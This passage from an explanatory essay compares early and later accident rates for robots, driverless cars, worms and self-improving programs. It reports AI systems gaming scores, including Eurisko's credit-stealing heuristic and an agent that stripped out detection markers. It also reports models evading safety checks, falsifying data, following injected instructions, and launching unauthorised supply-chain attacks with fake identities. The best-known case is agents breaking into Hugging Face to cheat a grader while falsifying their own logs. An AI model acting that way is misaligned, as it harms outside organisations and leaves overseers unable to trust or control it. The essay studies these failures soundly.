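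American data on deaths support the same conclusion. Layne searched the descriptions in a national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power. There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Unless robot use grew far more slowly in the United States than elsewhere, deaths per robot fell a good deal.

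Layne doesn't calculate a rate per robot, and the count of 41 is probably too low, since a short description might not mention a robot. The register allowed longer descriptions from 2011, which made later deaths easier to find and, if anything, makes the improvement look smaller than it was. An earlier NIOSH count, reported in IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety*, found at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The register had no separate code for robots, and people disagree on what a robot is, so careful researchers can easily arrive at different totals.

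Layne counted fewer than two deaths a year, and that number hardly changed as robots multiplied, so individual robots were probably most dangerous in the early years, when there were few of them. NIOSH expected annual deaths to rise.

### Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars are much better documented than factory robots in one respect, because some companies publish how far their cars have driven. The cars also drive among people who have had no training and cannot stay behind a fence.

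In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. Uber relied on a safety driver to take over in an emergency, but the driver was looking at her phone. The car had no broken parts, but its software had a design fault of the kind that testing is supposed to reveal. The human safeguard that made the testing acceptable also failed.

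In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging.

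Pulling over after a crash and using a pole to stop a runaway robot arm are normally sensible safety measures, but each made things worse in a situation its designers had not considered.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has by far the longest public record. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

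Waymo estimates the human rate from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The estimate for serious injuries has no such correction. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

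In an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Waymo rate is based on only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven so little there that this figure is probably based on two or three crashes.

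Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, which seems hard to reconcile with the independent figure of 35%. The two studies cover different periods and types of crash, and a car could plausibly avoid most dangerous collisions while having nearly as many minor ones as human drivers do. But Waymo's adjustment for the busiest parts of the city also produces a very high crash rate for human drivers there, more than three times the rate for Phoenix. A reader who doubts that adjustment has reason to put more weight on the independent figure.

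Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports other objections. Some critics think that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. The Cruise accident illustrates his point, since it would have added just one injury crash to a table like Waymo's.

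The same article mentions 797 Waymo crashes reported to the federal government in six months. That total includes minor collisions, because companies have to report any physical contact. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

### Were the first years worse?

Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. That is close to the rate that IIHS later found over 50 million. Hawkins (2023), in *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles*, gives an early rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.78 for people. Later updates, including Waymo's *From the road* (2026), show hardly any change in Waymo's advantage:

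| Driverless miles covered | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | not given |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's own injury rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67, but the early figure is based on only about three crashes, and the company has since expanded into different streets and cities. Each row also includes all the miles in the rows above it, which hides recent changes, but the newest miles can be separated out for Phoenix. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles there up to December 2025, and six months later the figure was 0.56. The two figures imply about 12 crashes in the 23.5 million miles driven in between, or 0.5 per million. The older rate would have produced about 14, so the improvement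 could easily be luck.

However, Waymo's project began at Google in 2009, and its cars spent years on the road with people ready to take over before they went driverless. They presumably had many of their early faults in those years, when a person could correct them. The flat record since then shows that a company can remove drivers without first going through a period of frequent injuries, but it doesn't show that the software was good from the beginning.

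Uber also tested with a person at the wheel, and its car killed somebody. IIHS's study attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise and 10 to the newer company Zoox, but IIHS could find mileage only for Waymo, so the study offers little help in comparing the companies' crash rates. Safety probably varied more between companies than over Waymo's driverless years, but the evidence for this is two well-investigated accidents rather than comparable rates.

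Uber and Cruise also have no later years to compare with their early ones. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. A study of only mature driverless fleets would leave out both companies, just as a study of only mature rockets would leave out the companies that gave up after a failed launch.

Even a company that has survived its early problems can face them again in a new setting. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. Its published comparison with human drivers was based on city streets, so no one could have predicted the problem from it.

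### Humanoid robots

Companies began putting humanoid robots into factories and public shows in larger numbers in 2025. Much of the public evidence about their dangers is video. In one clip that spread widely that May, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree hangs from a small crane and thrashes its arms and legs while two men back away. The clip shows a robot out of control, but not an injury or the cause of the thrashing. People do not usually post videos of robots standing still, so such clips are a poor guide to how often robots malfunction.

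Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, made a more serious allegation in a lawsuit filed in November 2025. He claimed that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure rejected the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His lawsuit is better evidence than an anonymous clip because he can be questioned about it, but it is still only one side's account.

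Existing safety measures do not suit these machines well. An interlock makes an ordinary robot arm safe by stopping it, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone if it loses power. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Layne adds that people and robots working together must be able to predict each other's movements, which is much harder to achieve than keeping a gate shut.

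Waymo publishes its miles driven along with its crashes, but humanoid makers have generally not published hours of operation together with falls and injuries. The only evidence is a few video clips and a disputed lawsuit, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for humanoids, even one as rough as the Swedish figure from 1977.

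## What happened with the first programs that spread or changed themselves?

The closest precedents for an early self-improving machine are programs that can copy themselves to other computers and programs that can rewrite their own code, although the first of them were very simple by today's standards. A factory robot is a weaker precedent, because it can hurt only the people within its reach and keeps the design its makers gave it.

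### The worm that crashed a hundred computers

By 1980 Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, had more than 100 computers on a local network, and many of them sat idle at night. Shoch and Hupp put the idle machines to work with a program that ran in segments on different computers (*The "Worm" Programs*, 1982). The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle computer and copied the program to it. Shoch and Hupp compared the program to the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which nobody can kill without destroying the network.

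They took some care over safety. A worm could not take over a computer in use, because a computer would load a copy only after replying that it was idle. They also left out the code for writing to disks, so a worm could not damage anybody's files.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning dozens of computers had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm soon reloaded itself and the machine crashed again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones were still running the worm. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines. It could still send itself to an idle computer, but the new copy crashed as it started, so the worm was always one segment short and kept searching for another machine.

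The researchers stopped the program with a single network message telling every segment to shut down. They had built in this emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern". About 100 dead machines remained around the building, and someone had to restart each one in person. If their guess about the corrupted copy is right, they were lucky, because the damage could have affected the code that responded to the stop message.

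The early failure was embarrassing but did little damage, and it led Shoch and Hupp to improve the design. They later identified other ways for a worm to grow too large. For example, if a network fault separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each would treat the other as dead and find a new partner, leaving two worms when the connection came back. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information, and made any segment that kept missing reports shut itself down. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" that could restrict or stop a worm that passed a size limit. After this test period, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

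### The Morris worm's copying rule

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the next famous worm on the Internet on 2 November 1988. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the Internet as a collection of networks with 60,000 computers. The worm broke into computers through flaws in common Unix programs and by guessing weak passwords. Morris said he wanted to measure the size of the network, according to *Morris Worm*, a page by the computer security company Radware.

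Morris had foreseen that the worm might copy itself too often. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* explains that the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and was supposed to skip it if so. But Radware reports that one time in seven, the worm copied itself anyway. Morris probably added this exception so that administrators could not protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had a copy.

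A simplified calculation shows why one in seven was far too often. Suppose every vulnerable computer already has the worm, and each copy tries one of these computers every hour. Under a strict rule against duplicates, the number of copies would stop growing. With the exception, it grows by a seventh every hour, so it doubles about every five hours. After a day there would be about 25 copies on each computer:

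*(8/7)^24 ≈ 25*

The check slows the growth by a factor of seven but doesn't stop it. These figures only illustrate the rule, because the real Morris worm had more complicated timing and an overloaded computer runs its copies more slowly.

By the next morning, infected computers had slowed to a small fraction of their normal speed. Radware puts the number affected at about 10% of the network, or 6,000 machines. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* gives the number only as "thousands" and says the disruption lasted many days.

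Shoch and Hupp could stop every copy of their Xerox worm with one message, and it ran only within one organisation, on computers whose owners had agreed to host it. Students and staff at several universities had to take apart captured copies of Morris's worm to learn what it did before they could find a cure. A single copy of either program could do little harm, but both programs overwhelmed people through the number of copies.

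Two well-known accidents show that the first serious failure of a self-copying program can affect thousands of machines overnight, so the usual picture of a first version as a single unreliable prototype fits such programs poorly. The accidents don't show how often early worms went wrong, because a worm that behaved as planned would seldom have made the news.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

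Neither worm was supposed to change as it spread. A self-improving program is designed to change, usually by repeatedly proposing a change to itself, testing the changed version and keeping the change if its score rises. This process doesn't require an explanation of why a change helped, so whether the program actually improves depends on whether the score measures the right thing.

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived Eurisko, one of the first programs that could change themselves, in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it". Each heuristic had a score from 0 to 1,000 for its worth. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as all its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another.

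Eurisko became known for winning a national tournament of Traveller, a war game about fleets of spaceships, in 1981 and 1982. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that the program won mainly by finding loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat did not mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, not learn about real naval warfare.

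Eurisko's own scoring had a loophole too. One of the first heuristics it created quickly rose to a score of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he could not see why it scored so well. Whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it was rewarded for work it had not done. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, says it "had learned how to cheat", although the heuristic had no concept of cheating. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

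Lenat found such tricks particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. In the end he set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. This heuristic was machine-made too, so it applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it early. Lenat calls this lucky. If Eurisko had deleted the heuristics in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

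Most of Eurisko's failures were more ordinary. Lenat hoped it would improve its own control code, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". When he gave it information about Lisp, the programming language it ran on, it found shortcuts that were faster but sometimes wrong. It also found a way to overwrite basic data that Lisp relied on, which destroyed the environment it was running in, and Lenat had trouble stopping it from doing it again. He concluded that a random change to a large program is likely to break it, and Dietterich expected the same of machine-designed machines.

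Eurisko could correct some of its own mistakes. It once loosened a heuristic's conditions so that the heuristic would seem relevant more often. Its records showed that the new version was not useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote heuristics against making similar changes. The scoring exposed this bad change, but it could not expose the heuristic that took undeserved credit, because that heuristic exploited the scoring itself.

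Lenat also supervised the program closely. While it was designing fleets, he read its results every morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, and removed heuristics he thought were wrong. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament victory. His account gives striking examples of failure but doesn't say how many heuristics went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

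### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter way for a program to change itself. His hypothetical "Gödel machine" would rewrite its code only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice. The self-rewriting program they describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses tests instead.

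Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The language model never changes. The agent modifies the code around the model, such as its tools and the steps it follows to solve a problem. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants.
2. The agent analyses the records of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
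3. It writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive.

This is more lenient than the basic loop, because an agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The leniency was useful, because twice in the best agent's ancestry a change lowered the score before later changes raised it to a new high. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder.

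After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20% at the start. The improvement carried over to a newer language model, with which the improved agent solved 59.5% of the problems and the original agent solved 19%. The improved agent also did better than the original on a different set of coding tasks.

But a fault in the language model affected the agents. The model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a software tool it had not used. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped to develop the system, describes how the model once produced a log showing that tests had passed when they had never run. The agent later treated the log as genuine and proceeded as if its changes had passed. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, but it looks more like a malfunction, since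 the agent itself relied on the false log.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the fault with the self-improvement loop. They had the agent's code attach special markers to the record of every real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool. They scored agents on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2, and ran the loop for 150 rounds.

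One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried several fixes, such as deleting fake tool output when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the check no longer detected the fault, which was still there. A program that selected agents by score alone would have chosen the agent that disabled the check over the one that had partly solved the problem.

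The researchers found this by reading the archive's record of code changes. The agent did no harm outside the experiment, because the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in any of the agents. A score based on three tasks was also easy to game, so the case is weak evidence about how often self-improving agents will disable a check, but better evidence that instructions alone will not prevent it.

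### Does safety decline as models train themselves?

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, but other systems do, by training the model on data or exercises that it has generated itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested several such models before and after this self-training, using measures such as how often a model refused unsafe requests, and found that safety fell in every one. The researchers suggest that each round of training removes a little more of the safe behaviour that the original developers had trained into the model.

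Safety declined in every model tested, which is stronger evidence of a general tendency than one agent removing some markers. Nobody intended this. It probably happened because the self-training was designed to improve ability and included nothing to maintain safety.

If that is the cause, developers could add safety to what the loop measures, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their agent that scored 1.67 is a small example of self-improvement making a system more reliable. They also warn that if the tests leave out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

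### How small losses add up

A simple calculation shows why even a slight tendency to lose safeguards could matter. Suppose that each change to a program preserves a particular safeguard with probability *p*. If the changes are independent and nobody repairs any damage, the chance that the safeguard survives *n* changes is

*p^n*

If *p* = 0.99, the safeguard's chance of surviving 100 changes is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, even though each change looks quite safe on its own. The safeguard is more likely than not to be gone after 69 changes. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes, each change would have to preserve it about 99.9% of the time.

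The 0.99 is only an illustration, and *n* can be smaller than the total number of agents produced. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in its main experiment, but they formed a branching tree, so fewer than 80 changes separated any one of them from the first.

The changes may not be independent either. Suppose that in 99 designs out of 100, self-modification cannot alter the safeguard, and that in the remaining design the first change destroys it. The safeguard's chance of surviving the first change is still 0.99, but its chance of surviving all 100 changes is also 0.99.

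Developers can also test the safeguard after every change and return to an earlier version whenever it fails. This breaks the assumption that errors go uncorrected. Suppose the test detects 90% of losses. The long-run result depends on which 10% it misses:

| | Safeguard in place after 100 changes | After 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 37% | about 0% |
| The test always misses the same tenth of possible losses | 90% | 37% |
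| The test misses a tenth at random each time | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the second row, one change in 1,000 causes a loss that no later test will ever detect, so the risk still accumulates, but ten times more slowly. In the third row, if one test misses a loss, the next will probably detect it, and the developers can then go back to a version that still has the safeguard. The risk at any moment therefore stays near 1 in 1,000, however many changes the program makes.

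Testing and rollback can stop the losses from adding up, so 37% is not a forecast for a well-run project. But the improvement in the third row requires tests with no permanent blind spots, which is hard to achieve.

### When testing and rollback fail

A test that doesn't measure a safeguard can't show that the safeguard has weakened, however often developers run it. A coding test, for example, won't reveal that an agent has become more willing to follow dangerous instructions. Developers can add tests only for dangers they have thought of.

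A program may also interfere with the test, as Eurisko's heuristic and the agent that removed the markers both did. After such a change, the program will pass every later test too, so frequent testing no longer helps. Lenat's protected code addressed this problem. Zhang and colleagues hid the code that checked for the markers, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code. But the agent could still edit the records that the hidden code checked, so a reliable test must protect both its code and the records it examines.

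The problem is more serious than the calculation suggests, because the figure of 0.99 assumes that safeguards are lost by accident, with the same probability at every change. If removing a safeguard raises the score, selection will favour versions without it. The agent that scored 2.0 reached that score after only two changes.

Rollback works only on what the developers control. They can restore an old version of an agent in an isolated environment, but restoring the original Morris worm on one computer would not have changed the copies on thousands of others. Rollback also can't unsend an agent's messages or repair machines it has damaged. A program that both changed and spread itself would be harder to correct than either Eurisko or the worms, because its copies could become different from one another.

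People also need enough time to notice a problem. Lenat read Eurisko's results every 12 hours, which was often enough because its mistakes stayed inside his computers. At Xerox, a small worm crashed about 100 machines in one night while nobody was supervising it.

### How far self-improving programs had gone by late 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine soon had successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey published in July 2026, describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is likely to be, instead of judging the agent mainly by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a task.

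Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the method of choosing parents outside their agents' control, mainly to save computing power, but this also kept part of the process fixed. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (September 2026) reports that Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the 2026 system Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that this has improved their performance in more than one field. Lenat tried something similar when he let Eurisko edit its control code, but got only bugs. Language models are much better programmers than Eurisko was, so this type of change is now practical.

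Developers can let a program edit its improvement procedure while keeping the tests that judge it, the record of changes and the limits on network access outside the program. But each part that becomes editable leaves fewer parts that developers can rely on to stay the same, and they have to decide in advance which parts to keep fixed.

These systems are still some distance from the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not retrain its own language model, a step Zhang and colleagues left for future work. In 2025 its best agent matched openly available, human-designed agents on SWE-bench but not the best proprietary ones, and the researchers did not know whether a longer run would have closed the gap. But systems that can reproduce autonomously, which worried Dietterich in 2015, now exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine researchers limited each new agent's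 time and network access, much as he had recommended.

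## Do newer AI models go wrong less often than the first ones?

Most AI models do not rewrite themselves. Their developers release a new one every few months, after correcting some of the faults people found in the last. If these corrections work as they do for other designs, each model should go wrong less often than the one before.

Two of the most famous early failures were Microsoft chatbots. In March 2016 the company put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In February 2023 the new chatbot in its Bing search engine told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Both chatbots embarrassed Microsoft, but they could do little except write text. By 2026 developers were testing agents, models that use software tools to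 carry out long tasks on their own, and some of the agents broke into the computers of real organisations.

The worst failures have clearly become more serious, but a few famous cases are not enough to establish how often models fail. It would help to have one series of measurements from Tay to the present, but developers keep changing their tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns that readers generally should not compare scores in its older safety reports with those in its latest ones.

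The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has searched several generations of them for "universal jailbreaks", general methods for making a model ignore its safety rules. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an account of the institute's first trends report in December 2025, the time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

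### Two OpenAI models on the same tests

Most other evidence about frequency comes from running two or three successive models through the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic safety check that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
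| Tried to get around a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the testing equipment during very hard hacking tasks | 55% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 19% | 3% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.2% |

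OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates are much higher than users would see.

Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol when OpenAI tested both models on conversations in which users had reported such errors. On coding tasks, Sol gave misleading reports of its own work four times as often as Astra did. When OpenAI gave the models a task that required a web search but disabled the search tool, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to answer without mentioning that the tool wasn't working.

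Astra was also harder to misuse. The testing company Gray Swan hid harmful instructions in web pages and other material that the models had to read. When it made 15 attempts in each scenario, at least one succeeded 27% of the time with Sol and 8.5% of the time with Astra.

OpenAI estimated how Sol and Astra would behave in ordinary work by having each model redo, in a simulation, the final step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring program flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. Both rates were low, and Astra's was about half of Sol's, but at Astra's rate a million such tasks would still produce about 630 flags.

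OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting progress, but the figures on falsified data in the last row come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In its test, Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo was cautious about Astra's low rates of misbehaviour because it had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

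Some of the improvement does not require a new model. In the simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave Sol written rules about when to stop and ask the user for approval, as it does by default for real users, its rate fell to 8.0%. The same rules reduced Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### An outside test with the opposite result

AISI also tested Astra before its release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the model appeared to have been left with internet access by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. Other AI models simulated all responses from the outside world, so the tested model could not reach a real computer.

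Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports researchers' finding that in 29.2% of runs, Astra tried, without being asked, to slip malicious code into software that outside developers maintained. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive the developers, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

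AISI had switched off the separate filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, to measure the model's own behaviour. The 29.2% therefore does not describe the product OpenAI sells. But the lack of filters alone cannot explain why Astra did worse than Sol, since OpenAI's own comparisons also left out such filters.

Clearer instructions made a large difference. In ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave, it took unauthorised action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. This correction is easy to make, but the remaining 8% is still a concern.

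Astra was more careful than its predecessors in one respect. In the same ten scenarios, it asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was always an automatic message to use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

This result is hard to reconcile with the third row of OpenAI's table. Both organisations gave the models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked something else instead. In OpenAI's test, Sol did so 55% of the time and Astra never did, but in AISI's test Astra did so far more often than Sol.

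Training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI built its test after a real incident in July and planted a tempting target inside the testing equipment. The company says it did not train Astra on this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra could have learned to leave the testing equipment alone but not strangers' software.

Ability probably matters as well. The attack in AISI's simulation takes many steps, and models often got stuck partway, for example while trying to open an account. A model that is better at getting past such obstacles will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to attack, so a rise in completed attacks doesn't necessarily mean that models' judgement has got worse.

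AISI had already looked for a relationship between ability and rule-breaking across several companies' models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July. An automatic monitor searched the records of hacking tests for actions that were outside the task's limits or that the rules forbade. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 12.6%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. If so, a new model could be better or worse than the last.

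### The attack on Hugging Face

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests on 8 July. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days.

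Much of this activity was an attempt to cheat the program that scored the tests. The agents soon worked out the correct answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had apparently never set it up to do. On 11 July the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. METR thinks the attack's main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

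METR warns that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous volume of records, and that those tools were often unreliable. The exact numbers could be wrong, but the general course of events is not in much doubt, because OpenAI gives a similar account. OpenAI says an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

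Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. At Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, the head of the team that looks for dangers in the company's models told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident".

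OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used an internal system to communicate with one another in ways nobody expected, and in early July, agents caused an outage by breaking into the same system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The attack was misalignment rather than malfunction. METR found that the agents recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, so it counts as misalignment even under the narrow definition that requires an AI to know what its developer wants. The attack also fits poorly with the prediction that advanced systems will mostly fail inconsistently, with no stable goal, because hundreds of agents pursued the same goal for days. But they did so partly because they misunderstood the scoring, so the attack mixed the two kinds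 of failure.

### Other tests that reached the real world

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment run by another company, and that someone had mistakenly left it connected to the open internet.

AISI had a similar accident, which it contained within about an hour of discovering it. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the 10 runs must have included more than one action, so these counts do not measure how often each model misbehaved.

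AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had named the networks they were allowed to attack, but according to OpenAI it had not explained what they were allowed to do on the rest of the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause of the incident.

OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics and gained access to non-public files. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the agents also targeted a service that distributes Ruby software, a German coding forum and two US government websites. OpenAI also found that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites more than 50 times.

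The published accounts of these incidents do not describe any physical injuries, and most of the break-ins happened during tests or training with safeguards reduced. The incidents are still much more serious than a chatbot being rude, because they harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring improved after July. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages for days. But one agent contacting a chatbot is easier to stop than 700 attacking a company, and a fast program can do a lot in two and a half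 hours.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

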